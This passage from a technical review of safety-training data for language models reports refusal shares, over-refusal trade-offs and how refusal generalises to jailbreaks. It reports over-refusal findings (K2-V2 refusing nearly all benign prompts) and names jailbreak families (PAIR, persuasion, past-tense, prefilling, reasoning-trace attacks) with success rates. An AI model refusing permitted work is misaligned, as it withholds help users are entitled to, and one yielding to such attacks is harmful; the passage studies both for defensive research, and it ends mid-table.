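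The paper's main results cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, chat and tool use, but include no test of refusals, so they don't show whether 4,000 safety examples were enough. The number of safety examples may also be higher. Another 4.6 million chat examples use prompts from LMSYS and WildChat, the collections of real conversations in which the WildJailbreak researchers found thousands of harmful prompts. If the model writing the answers refused any of the prompts in these 4.6 million examples, those refusals would also teach refusal, even though they aren't labelled as safety data.

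The company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. It also trained a separate model, the "alignment/safety teacher", to pass its behavior on to Beam. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's SFT data and had a fixed weight of 5% in its reinforcement learning (RL), according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026).

| Training data | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
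|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, SFT | 4,000 | About 26.6 million | 0.015% |
| Beam's safety teacher, SFT | – | – | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Beam's safety teacher, RL | – | – | 5% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference training | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |

These shares aren't quite comparable. Olmo 3's safety collections include many harmless prompts with helpful answers, so refusals make up less than 3.8% of its mix. Beam's 1.6% applies to only one of the two teachers that shaped the final model.

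### How Reflection built Beam's safety data

Beam's other teacher learned coding, reasoning and tool use through very large-scale RL. Reflection trained both teachers from the same pretrained model, then used on-policy distillation to train the final model on both teachers' probabilities.

The safety prompts include direct requests, jailbreak attempts and benign look-alikes, and they cover every kind of harm in Reflection's policy. Reflection collected them in repeated rounds:

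1. Train a model on the current data.
2. Generate prompts that make this model help with something harmful or refuse something harmless.
3. Add the successful prompts to the data for the next round.

The rounds concentrate the data on mistakes the model still makes, so the 1.6% may reflect how many useful failures Reflection found rather than a ratio chosen in advance.

Reflection generated the reasoning traces in two stages. In the first, which follows deliberative alignment, a model with the safety policy in its prompt generated several traces and answers for each request, and a judge discarded any that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In the second, another model rewrote the remaining traces to read as general reasoning about safety, without reciting the policy.

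Because of the rewriting, Beam's traces make sense without a policy, whereas STAR-1's traces cite sections of a policy that the trained model never sees.

Some examples are conversations in which an earlier reply is harmful. The teacher trains only on the last reply, where it refuses to go further, so it learns to recover after a bad start. This is useful against prefilling attacks.

#### Reinforcement learning and its side effect

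The RL safety tasks included single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tool-use tasks, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. If the 5% weight is a share of tasks, about 4.2% of all RL tasks were harmful and 0.8% were harmless safety tasks. Reflection left out tasks that the teacher already handled reliably after SFT.

A judge passes a response if it answers a harmless request, or if it responds to a harmful one by refusing or steering the user elsewhere. For a jailbreak, the judge also sees the original request behind the disguise, and for a tool task, it sees the unsafe action that the model should avoid.

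Reflection tested each stage with its own benchmark, Iris Safety Evaluations. RL raised the pass rate on harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered it on harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation into the final model then partly reversed both changes, by −4.4% and +9.9%. These are relative changes. Assuming that each one compares a stage with the one before it, the final scores imply approximate scores for the earlier stages:

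| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher after SFT | About 86% | About 83% |
| Teacher after RL | About 93% | About 74% |
| Final Beam model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

RL made the teacher more cautious with both kinds of request, as one might expect with so many harmful tasks in the mix. The final model was only about three points better than the SFT teacher on harmful requests and slightly worse on harmless ones. Reflection saw the same back-and-forth in several training rounds. The benchmark scores responses in much the same way as the RL judge, so an independent test might show a different balance.

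### Reading Olmo 3's safety scores

Olmo 3's results on WildJailbreak's test prompts show why a developer needs both error rates to judge a mix. Ettinger and colleagues report the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and the share of adversarial benign prompts that it answers, so higher is better for both. WildGuard classifies whether each response is a refusal. A harmless response to a harmful prompt counts as a failure if it isn't a refusal, so the first score is not exactly 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR).

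The last column of the table averages the two scores, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything would again get 50%. K2-V2 is a 70-billion-parameter model from another open project, LLM360.

| Model and stage | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, after SFT | 17.6% | 99.2% | 58.4% |
| After preference training | 17.5% | 99.6% | 58.6% |
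| After RL, version 3.0 | 25.6% | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| After longer RL, version 3.1 | 71.7% | 92.3% | 82.0% |
| K2-V2 | 99.6% | 5.7% | 52.7% |

K2-V2 gets an almost perfect score on harmful prompts, but it also refuses nearly all the benign ones, so on this test it is hardly better than a model that refuses everything. Version 3.0 of Olmo 3 Think refuses only about one of the 250 benign prompts, but it refuses too few of the harmful ones. Version 3.1 is by far the best balanced, although it refuses about 19 of the benign prompts.

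The overall safety score hides this. It averages six tests, and K2-V2 has the highest score of the three, at 88.5, compared with 83.6 for version 3.1 and 68.8 for version 3.0. Four of the tests only reward a model for avoiding harmful responses. A model that refused everything would get about 100 on each of those, 50 on WildJailbreak, and 44.4 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are harmful:

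$$\frac{100+100+100+100+50+44.4}{6}\approx 82.4$$

A useless model would therefore score almost as well as version 3.1. A developer who used this average to choose a safety mix could easily pick one that causes severe over-refusal.

XSTest doesn't reveal the problem either, since K2-V2 scores 87.9 on it. It had the same blind spot in the 2024 WildJailbreak experiments.

#### What changed between the versions

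Ettinger and colleagues made version 3.1 by continuing the RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same prompts, so the rise from 25.6% to 71.7% did not come from a larger share of safety data. They highlight gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and describe scores on most other benchmarks as largely unchanged.

Olmo 3's RL data has no listed safety collection, but 7,129 of its 104,869 prompts come from Tülu 3's SFT data, which also supplied Olmo 3's safety prompts. Ettinger and colleagues filtered this sample for difficulty and removed prompts centred on code or mathematics. Some safety prompts could have passed those filters, and the longer run would have repeated them many times. The judge that scores chat answers might also give higher scores to answers that refuse harmful prompts from real users. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

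After the longer run, the model also did better on tests outside WildJailbreak, so whatever caused the improvement, the model did not just learn to recognise that dataset's style. The share of DAN jailbreaks it refused rose from 20.2% to 54.7%, and its score on StrongREJECT, which Ettinger and colleagues did not use during development, rose from 80.8 to 90.5.

#### Why 40,000 examples achieved so little

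The low score after SFT is just as surprising. The 32B model had trained on 40,002 WildJailbreak examples, yet it refused only 17.6% of the harmful test prompts. In the 2024 experiments, training on just 2,000 examples of all four kinds lowered a Llama 2 model's ASR to 9.5% on the same test. The two studies use different measures, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

The answers are a more likely reason. The 2024 dataset paired every harmful prompt with a refusal, while Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers. R1 often complies with jailbreaks. In the SafeChain study, Llama Guard labelled 43% of the R1 models' answers to WildJailbreak prompts as unsafe. The filters that Ettinger and colleagues list for the SFT data remove faults such as incomplete reasoning and excessive repetition, but none checks for harmful answers. Some of the 3.8% may therefore have taught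 the model to comply.

After SFT, the results were very different for Instruct, the version of Olmo that answers without first reasoning. The 32B Instruct model refused 83.5% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and answered 86.9% of the benign ones. Preference training changed these figures to 51.5% and 99.6%, and RL then changed them to 60.5% and 98.8%. Later stages can thus undo much of the caution that a model learns from its SFT mix, so that it answers more benign prompts but refuses fewer harmful ones.

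### Testing the effect of safety data on other skills

Ettinger and colleagues also tested how each kind of data affects general ability. They trained an older Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 safety examples added. With the safety examples, the average score on nine general tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9.

Most of this gain came from AlpacaEval, a chat test, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The original data contained no ordinary conversations, so the safety examples probably also taught the model to chat. Without AlpacaEval, the average rose by only 0.25 points. Two coding scores fell, by 3.7 and 1.6 points. Overall, these results fit Tülu 3's finding that safety data has little effect on other skills.

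A second experiment seems to contradict it. Ettinger and colleagues varied the prompts in the Instruct model's preference training, leaving out or increasing one subject at a time. The table shows some of the results. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Preference data | Coding (HumanEval+) | Instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
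| All subjects | 68.5 | 79.3 | 45.4 | 54.3 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 74.7 | 35.4 | 51.0 |
| Without code | 65.9 | 75.8 | 40.6 | 53.6 |
| With extra code | 51.7 | 76.0 | 36.3 | 51.1 |

Leaving out the safety prompts cut the coding score by 17.5 points, much more than leaving out the code prompts did. But adding extra code prompts cut it by almost as much as leaving out the safety prompts. No direct reason is obvious for why fewer safety prompts and more code prompts should both hurt coding. The score may simply vary a lot between training runs, and each mix was trained only once.

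Ettinger and colleagues conclude that every subject was useful but that they could not systematically find the best ratios because prompts on one subject often improve scores on another. None of the nine tests measures safety, so the experiment can't show how many safety prompts a model needs to become safe.

### The Manacá scan

Menezes and colleagues tested this more directly on their small Brazilian-Portuguese model, after learning from a mistake that the balance mattered. They had increased the refusal examples to 1,539 but kept only 200 general examples, so the general share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. The resulting model, v2, refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also refused half of the 34 harmless ones.

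To correct this, they raised the number of general examples to 1,700 for v3, and wrong refusals fell from 17 to 8. The model still refused some legitimate requests, such as a user asking how to support a friend in crisis. For v4, they increased the helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples about crises. Wrong refusals fell to 4, while the share of general data stayed at about 48%. On a larger test of 184 harmless prompts, v4 refused 9.2%.

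The change from v3 to v4 suggests that the choice of harmless examples can matter as much as their number. A general example, such as a request for a summary, does little to teach the model to treat a question about a suicidal friend differently from a harmful request.

Menezes and colleagues then varied only the amount of general data. All six mixes had the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and general examples made up 10% to 60% of the total. The table leaves out the 20% mix, which also had no failures on harmful prompts.

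| General data | Refusals as a share of the mix | Harmful prompts handled safely (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% general data, the mix with the highest combined score for safety and over-refusal. The evidence for that exact figure is weak, because the mixes from 30% to 60% differ by only one to three prompts in either column. They acknowledge this and plan tests with 150–300 prompts of each kind. The drop from 11 wrong refusals to 3 is more convincing, and indicates that 10% general data was too little for this model.

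The scan also changed the length of training. The mix with 10% general data contains about 2,020 examples, and the one with 60% contains about 4,550. The model went through each mix the same number of times, so it trained for more than twice as many steps on the largest mix as on the smallest. Some of the difference could come from the extra training rather than the ratio.

### Why no single ratio follows

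Manacá's recommended mix is about half refusals, while safety data of every kind makes up less than 4% of Olmo 3's SFT data. Most of this difference comes from what each team counts. Manacá's safety mix was a short final stage, after the model had trained on 291,223 general examples. Manacá v4's 1,539 refusals make up 44% of its safety stage but only 0.5% of all its SFT data. If only the final stage counts, STAR-1's safety share is 100%, because its researchers fine-tuned finished reasoning models on its 1,000 examples alone.

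Shares of examples can also differ greatly from shares of text. Because the SFT loss is a sum over tokens, a long answer has more influence than a short one. Suppose that safety examples make up 4% of a mix and average 500 tokens, while the others are long solutions averaging 5,000. Safety then accounts for only about 0.4% of the tokens:

$$\frac{0.04\times 500}{0.04\times 500+0.96\times 5000}\approx 0.004$$

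If the developer switched to shorter math solutions, the safety data would have more influence even if the number of examples stayed the same.

The number of safety examples may matter more than their share of the mix. In the WildJailbreak scaling experiment, the first 2,000 safety examples produced about four fifths of the total gain, although they made up only 1.3% of the mix. But the amount of general data was constant, so the number and share of safety examples rose together. Menezes and colleagues instead kept the number of safety examples constant and increased the general data. Neither experiment tested the effect of making the whole mix ten times larger at the same ratio.

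The amount of safety data needed also depends on the training method. Fu and colleagues report that their on-policy method, OPSA, was less sensitive than SFT to the size of the training set, so developers can't assume that another method needs as much safety data as SFT does.

Models trained on the same data with the same method can differ in how cautious they become. After OPSA training, the five models that Fu and colleagues tested refused between 7.6% and 20.8% of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts. Size alone doesn't predict the refusal rate, which was lowest for Qwen3-0.6B, highest for Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.3% for the larger Qwen3-8B.

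Reflection did find a clear effect of size when it enlarged Beam's safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and recipe the same. The larger teacher's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms, and its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Developers often test mixes on a small model to save computing time. Ettinger and colleagues did this when they designed the RL mix on the 7B version of Olmo 3 and reused it for the 32B version. A safety mix chosen this way may contain more harmless examples than the larger model needs, and too few harmful ones.

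## Does refusal learned from these sets carry over to requests outside them?

A deployed model gets requests that weren't in its training data. They can differ from that data in four ways, and a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others. The table continues the therapy-notes example.

| What is new | Example | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | The same request about a colleague, from the same prompt writer | A held-out part of the training collection |
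| The harm topic | A request for help with tax fraud, if the training data had nothing on fraud | A benchmark with other categories |
| The form | The request in disguise, in another language, over several turns, or as a task for an agent that can open files | Jailbreak and agent tests |
| The person behind it | Somebody who really wants the notes and keeps trying | Prompts from real conversations |

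Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, describe the problem with a classic result about models that meet unfamiliar data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, in this case the attack success rate (ASR). The term $d$ is the distance between the training prompts and the test prompts in the model's internal activity, and $\lambda$ is error that this kind of model can't avoid. If a model represents a disguised request much like a plain one, $d$ is small and a low training error carries over. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large $d$ allows almost any failure rate but doesn't prove that the model will fail.

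### Test prompts in the training data

Overlap between training and test data makes refusal seem to carry over better than it will in use. STAR-1's source pool includes HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, so its training data should be checked for shared prompts before a STAR-1 model's score on either set is relied on. Wang, Tu and colleagues removed duplicates within the pool using n-grams, TF-IDF and sentence embeddings, but this doesn't remove prompts that the pool shares with a test set.

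Prompts shared between training and test sets are hard to remove completely. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and detects when an answer becomes unsafe. Before testing it on JailbreakBench requests, they filtered out the AdvBench training prompts that also appear in JailbreakBench. The filter removed nine of AdvBench's 520 prompts, but JailbreakBench took 18 from AdvBench, so some may have been missed because their wording had changed. The researchers also trained on 520 disguised AdvBench prompts, which matches the size of the full set, so this training data may have included disguised versions of the removed prompts.

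WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat conversations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tried to measure how much this shared source helps a detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The detector, HERALD, is a small classifier that tracks how a prompt's representation changes through the layers of a language model. The researchers selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share few two-word sequences with WildGuardMix and use disguises they considered absent from it. The table gives F1 scores.

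| Detector | Trained on WildGuardMix by the researchers | All WildJailbreak test prompts | 412 low-overlap prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo 2 7B | Yes | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 95.8 | 93.1 | 2.7 |
| Two simpler detectors on the same models | Yes | 79.4–94.2 | 75.9–90.1 | 3.5–4.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | No | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

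The last two detectors also did worse, so the 412 prompts are probably harder for detectors in general. The detectors trained on WildGuardMix lost only about one point more on average, which suggests a small benefit from the shared source. This could be an underestimate because the two groups of prompts may still be similar. The researchers list fictional framing among the disguises missing from WildGuardMix, but WildGuardMix uses the same rewriting method as WildJailbreak. The experiment also measured detection of harmful prompts rather than refusal, and a model trained to refuse could depend more or less on familiar wording than a detector does.

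Replacing the whole training set had a larger effect. When HERALD was trained on Aegis, another safety dataset, instead of WildGuardMix, its F1 on HarmBench fell from about 98 to 85–89, depending on the underlying model.

#### Training on the benchmarks themselves

In *TAP*, Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) used several standard benchmarks as training data for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. They reserved one position in the text for a decision to answer, wait, ask for clarification or refuse. The 2,851 harmful training prompts came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and paraphrases of HarmBench's training prompts, and the researchers checked them for leaked test prompts.

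The resulting 8-billion-parameter model refused all 144 held-out HarmBench prompts, all 313 StrongREJECT prompts and all 200 harmful XSTest prompts, and it refused none of the 750 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench.

A version of the model trained on a narrower set of 456 harmful prompts caught only 20.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts. Training on 500 prompts drawn from all parts of the larger set raised this to 99.5%. The two training sets are almost the same size, so the variety of prompts must explain most of the difference. Preeti and colleagues also attribute the model's good results to coverage of the kinds of prompts in the tests.

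Removing the HarmBench paraphrases from training left the score on held-out HarmBench prompts at 100%. However, JailbreakBench stayed in the training data, and it contains prompts from HarmBench and from the competition set on which HarmBench was modelled, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that refusal carries over to unfamiliar requests.

The XSTest result is also unclear. The paper describes the XSTest prompts as unseen in training, but it also reports an experiment that removed XSTest prompts from the training data, and the model then caught 89% of the harmful XSTest prompts instead of 100%. If the main model did train on XSTest prompts, its score on them is weak evidence of how it handles new requests.

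### Near-duplicates and sinister wording

Prompts held out from a benchmark may also closely resemble the ones used for training. Golchin and Wetter compared every prompt in AdvBench with every other. More than 45% were near-identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts had no match, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K's school mathematics questions.

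HarmBench is much less repetitive than AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of HarmBench prompts had a match, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size. The contrast between AdvBench and GSM8K may be partly due to format, because AdvBench's prompts are one-line commands while most GSM8K questions are short stories with names and numbers.

These duplicates undermine a random split. Suppose a researcher trains on 80% of AdvBench and tests on the rest. A test prompt with a near-identical partner has at least an 80% chance that a partner is in the training data, so at least

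$$0.45\times 0.8 = 0.36$$

or 36% of the test prompts would have a near copy there. The researcher could report excellent results on "unseen" prompts that differ from the training prompts by a word or two.

Duplicates also shrink the test. If every near-identical pair at 0.95 counts as one request, AdvBench has at most about 403 different requests:

$$520\times\left(0.55+\frac{0.45}{2}\right)\approx 403$$

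Larger groups, such as the 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, reduce the number further.

Golchin and Wetter also looked at the most common words and phrases in the two sets. Many are openly sinister, such as "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". The researchers argue that even unskilled wrongdoers seldom incriminate themselves like this. This is plausible, but the audit can't show how rare such language is in real misuse. It compares the prompts only with mathematics questions, not a sample of real misuse.

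All ten models in the study refused far less often when alarming words were removed from the requests but the harmful purpose remained. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that small fine-tuned models had partly learned to respond to such words.

The old prompts are still useful because their direct requests test a minimum standard. A model that helps someone who openly announces a crime is unlikely to be safe with someone who hides their intent. Some people also ask plainly. A failure on these sets is therefore still a warning, as it was for the R1 models.

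### What plain refusals teach

Wang, Qin and colleagues tested how far training on short refusals carries over to new attacks. They started from the pretrained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The smaller training set had 800 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and 2,500 ordinary prompts with helpful answers, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000. GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

They then trained the same models on the same harmful prompts with reasoning before each refusal, a method they call Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG). Each cell in the table gives the ASR, as judged by Llama Guard 3, for the smaller training set and then the larger one.

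| Test | 8B, plain refusals | 70B, plain refusals | 8B, SRG | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 7.5% → 3.5% | 11.0% → 1.5% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 4.0% → 0.0% |
| Jailbreak templates shared online | 31.5% → 45.5% | 55.0% → 70.0% | 4.5% → 4.0% | 11.0% → 4.0% |
| Cipher-style role play | 50.0% → 58.0% | 96.5% → 94.5% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 18.5% → 0.0% |
| Past-tense wording | 66.0% → 50.0% | 69.0% → 40.0% | 19.0% → 17.0% | 37.0% → 19.0% |
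| Persuasion | 84.0% → 92.0% | 86.0% → 72.0% | 72.0% → 44.0% | 64.0% → 38.0% |

The direct requests came from HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, neither of which supplied the training prompts. Plain refusals therefore carried over well to direct requests from new sources, but badly to new forms of request. The larger training set made the 8B model worse on three of the four attacks.

The extra refusals were not necessarily harmful in themselves. The larger set had twelve times as many ordinary examples but only about six times as many harmful ones, so the share of refusals fell from 24% to 14%. A model trained on more ordinary instructions may also follow a jailbreak's instructions more faithfully.

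#### Did the model know better?

The researchers then tested whether the attacks were too hard for these models. They let each model answer a prompt many times and counted an attack as successful only if every answer was unsafe. This reverses the Best-of-N attack described earlier, which needs only one harmful answer. With 64 answers per prompt, the 8B model's ASR fell from 45.5% to 5.0% on the online templates and from 92.0% to 32.0% on persuasion. They conclude that the model had the knowledge to handle these attacks but didn't use it consistently.

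That reading is generous, because a model that answered safely only 5% of the time would still produce at least one safe answer in 64 attempts about 96% of the time ($1-0.95^{64}\approx 0.96$). Random sampling can also produce muddled answers that a judge labels safe. Still, the result shows that the model could produce safe answers after training.

The model's internal activity gives better support for the idea of a shortcut. Direct harmful requests formed a group well apart from ordinary requests, while disguised ones were mixed in with the ordinary ones. In the formula, $d$ was large. The model had learned a boundary that worked for direct requests but didn't apply it to the same kind of harm when it was disguised.

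#### Reasoning with guidelines

SRG resembles deliberative alignment. GPT-4o receives each harmful prompt with guidelines on how to reason, and writes a trace in which it works step by step, reflects on its progress and gives its reasoning a safety score from 0 to 1. It ends the trace by deciding to refuse based on the lowest score. Two other models discard traces that don't follow the guidelines or don't end in a refusal. The researchers then remove the guidelines from the prompts before training.

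With the larger training set, SRG lowered the average attack success rate on the four attacks from 61.4% to 16.3% for the 8B model and from 69.1% to 15.3% for the 70B model. Persuasion still succeeded most often, at 44% for the 8B model and 38% for the 70B model.

Part of this improvement came from adding reflection and a safety score to the reasoning. In a smaller experiment with an 8B model, training on step-by-step traces without reflection gave an ASR of 30.0% on the online templates, close to the 31.5% for plain refusals. Adding reflection and a score lowered it to 11.0%, and tying the final decision to the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, a model trained without that tie gave its draft a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. The vision-language models trained on TiS could also give unsafe answers after safe traces.

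The PAIR attack was harder to resist. It succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B SRG model and 58% against the 70B one, compared with 96% and 94% after training on plain refusals. When the researchers added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompts, the SRG rates fell to 14% and 4%. But they wrote that guideline after seeing which PAIR attacks worked, so the lower rates don't measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack.

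Two comparisons limit the case for SRG. The researchers applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already safety-tuned, and compared it with latent adversarial training (LAT) and representation rerouting (RR), two methods that act on a model's internal activity during training.

| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | With SRG | RR | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates shared online | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
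| Past-tense wording | 21.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Persuasion | 32.0% | 26.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

RR and LAT did better than SRG on all three tests, so written reasoning isn't the only way to make refusals carry over, and it wasn't the best here. Before any extra training, Meta's model was already far more robust than the models Wang, Qin and colleagues had trained on plain refusals. Their finding about shortcuts may therefore apply mainly to small, simple training sets, and much less to a developer's full post-training.

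Models trained with SRG scored slightly higher on average in coding, mathematics and tool use than models trained on plain refusals. The paper's main experiments don't measure over-refusal, so some of SRG's resistance to attacks could come from refusing anything unusual.

### Learning to judge an answer

A model can learn about safety without refusals to imitate. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models only to judge whether their own answers were safe. They first tested what ordinary safety training teaches by having the R1 models label answers to WildJailbreak prompts as safe or unsafe. The table gives the F1 scores.

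| Model | Random guessing | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 85.9 |
| R1-8B | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| R1-14B | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 89.3 |

Training on STAR-1 made all three models safer but worse at recognising unsafe answers. Yong and Bach found that reasoning models labelled nearly all harmful StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe. The two results are compatible, because it is easier to recognise that a blunt request is harmful than to judge an answer to a disguised one. The last column somewhat overstates the method's performance, since Claude Sonnet 4 supplied both the reference labels and the training judgements.

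The method, called SInternal, uses harmful and benign prompts from WildJailbreak and STAR-1. Its training examples are made in three steps:

1. The model answers each prompt eight times.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the answers along with a list of safety concerns, explains what is wrong or right with each one, and ends with a verdict of safe or unsafe.
3. For each harmful prompt that drew both kinds of answer, the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe answer with their critiques. For each benign prompt, they keep one.

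The model then trains on about 6,000 critiques and verdicts. The answers appear only as material to judge, so the model is not trained to write refusals. The table compares SInternal with STAR-1 on R1-14B. Fortress is a separate jailbreak benchmark, the prompts in Jailbreak-R1 come from a model trained to write attacks, and H-CoT attacks the reasoning trace.

| Test | Before | STAR-1 | SInternal |
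|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (ASR) | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| WildJailbreak (ASR) | 44.4% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| Fortress (ASR) | 52.6% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (ASR) | 41.5% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| H-CoT (ASR) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 95.6% | 94.0% | 98.0% |

SInternal matched STAR-1 on direct requests and did better on disguised ones, without refusing more harmless requests on XSTest. Some of SInternal's training prompts came from WildJailbreak, so Fortress is a better test of whether its refusals carry over to a new source. Across the three models, SInternal led STAR-1 by 8 to 11 percentage points on Fortress and by 5 to 12 points on WildJailbreak. The similar leads suggest that training on WildJailbreak prompts explains little of SInternal's advantage.

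The written critiques helped with unfamiliar attacks. Training R1-14B on verdicts alone left its attack success rate (ASR) at 2.9% on StrongREJECT but 46.8% on Fortress, close to the rate before training. Training it on critiques without verdicts gave 7.3% on StrongREJECT and 18.8% on Fortress. Testing only direct requests would therefore have wrongly suggested that the verdicts mattered more.

Zhang and colleagues think SInternal works because the model starts checking its own answers while it reasons. On adversarial prompts, GPT-4o labeled 50.4% of traces as containing such a check after SInternal, compared with 28.4% after STAR-1 and 16.0% before training. Responses with a check were safe at least 95% of the time in each case. But checking can't be the whole explanation, because responses without a check also became safer. The reported rates imply that about 58% of these were safe after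 SInternal, compared with 45% after STAR-1 and 17% before training.

#### Adding reinforcement learning

The researchers then applied the same reinforcement learning (RL) to each model. It rewarded safe answers to harmful prompts, and answers to benign prompts that were safe and not refusals. The table gives the ASR on Fortress.

| Model | SFT on STAR-1 only | RL only | STAR-1, then RL | SInternal, then RL |
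|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| R1-8B | 26.2% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| R1-14B | 28.2% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 5.2% |

RL alone did better on this unfamiliar test than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on STAR-1, even though both used STAR-1's prompts. Starting RL from SInternal lowered the rates further. Even with this combination, the best of those tested, the attack on reasoning traces still succeeded 38–64% of the time. That test probably has only 50 prompts, the number in the public H-CoT set that Xu and colleagues used, so its rates are less precise.

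### When transfer comes from suspicion

A system can get a low ASR on new attacks by treating almost everything as dangerous. Xu and colleagues trained their safety classifier on answers to plain AdvBench prompts, prompts disguised in one way, and 50 harmless XSTest prompts. They then tested it against seven kinds of attack, six of which were not in its training data.

When any alarm from the classifier led straight to a refusal, the average ASR for Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 1%, but the model also refused 73% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter R1 model, the ASR was 2% and the over-refusal rate was 64%. The classifier was trained on one disguise, and the over-refusal rates suggest that much of its apparent success in recognising six others came from a low threshold for alarm.

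After an alarm, SafeSpec's full method deletes the suspicious passage, reminds the model to check for harm, generates 20 possible continuations and keeps the one the classifier rates safest. For Qwen3-32B, this gave an average ASR of 7% and an over-refusal rate of 10%. ASR was 4% for the disguise used in training and 1–13% for the others, so most of the protection carried over. But that protection comes from combining the classifier, the reminder and multiple continuations, and a model trained only on the same prompts might do much worse.

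### New topics, languages and agent tasks

Researchers have studied new ways of disguising harmful requests far more than new harmful topics. A clean experiment would remove one topic, such as fraud, from the training data and then test the model on it. The main experiments on SRG and SInternal don't do this. Their test sets come from new sources but cover broadly the same kinds of harm as the training data.

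Results for HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts, hint that refusal may carry over better to some sets than to others. After training on WildGuardMix, the version for OLMo 2 had an F1 of 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests and 97.4 on HarmBench, but only 74.6 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, and 73.1 on OpenAI's moderation data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* attributes the lower scores to harms that are implicit or depend on context. Another reason may be that the sets define harm differently, since the best of four other detectors reached only 78.9 on ToxicChat and 81.5 on OpenAI's data.

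There is less evidence on whether refusal carries over to other languages. The attacks used to test SRG and SafeSpec include no translations. *WildGuardMix* is mainly English, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* recommends testing its detector, and preferably retraining it, before using it in another language. SORRY-Bench's translated variants allow a direct comparison between languages. The Manacá model's high safety rate on Portuguese prompts doesn't show transfer between languages, because its refusal training was also in Portuguese.

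Conversations over several turns are a partial exception. One of the seven attacks on SafeSpec builds up its request gradually. It succeeded 55% of the time against an undefended Qwen3-32B and 5% of the time when SafeSpec was added. The result is encouraging for a classifier trained on answers to single prompts, but it covers one attack method and 100 requests.

Refusal learned from chat data may not carry over to agent tasks, where a model can do harm by sending a message or deleting a file as well as through what it writes. A model that has learned to begin its answer with an apology may still delete the file. Beam's developers trained it on harmful tool-use tasks, so we can't tell from its results whether training on refusals from chat data would have been enough.

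### Prompts from real users

WildChat is the closest of STAR-1's tests to real misuse because people typed its prompts into a working chatbot. The table shows the R1-7B results from Wang, Tu and colleagues, converted into shares of unsafe responses.

| Test | Prompts | Before | After STAR-1 | Failures removed | Ordinary chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 63.9% | 1.0% | 98% | 4.5% |
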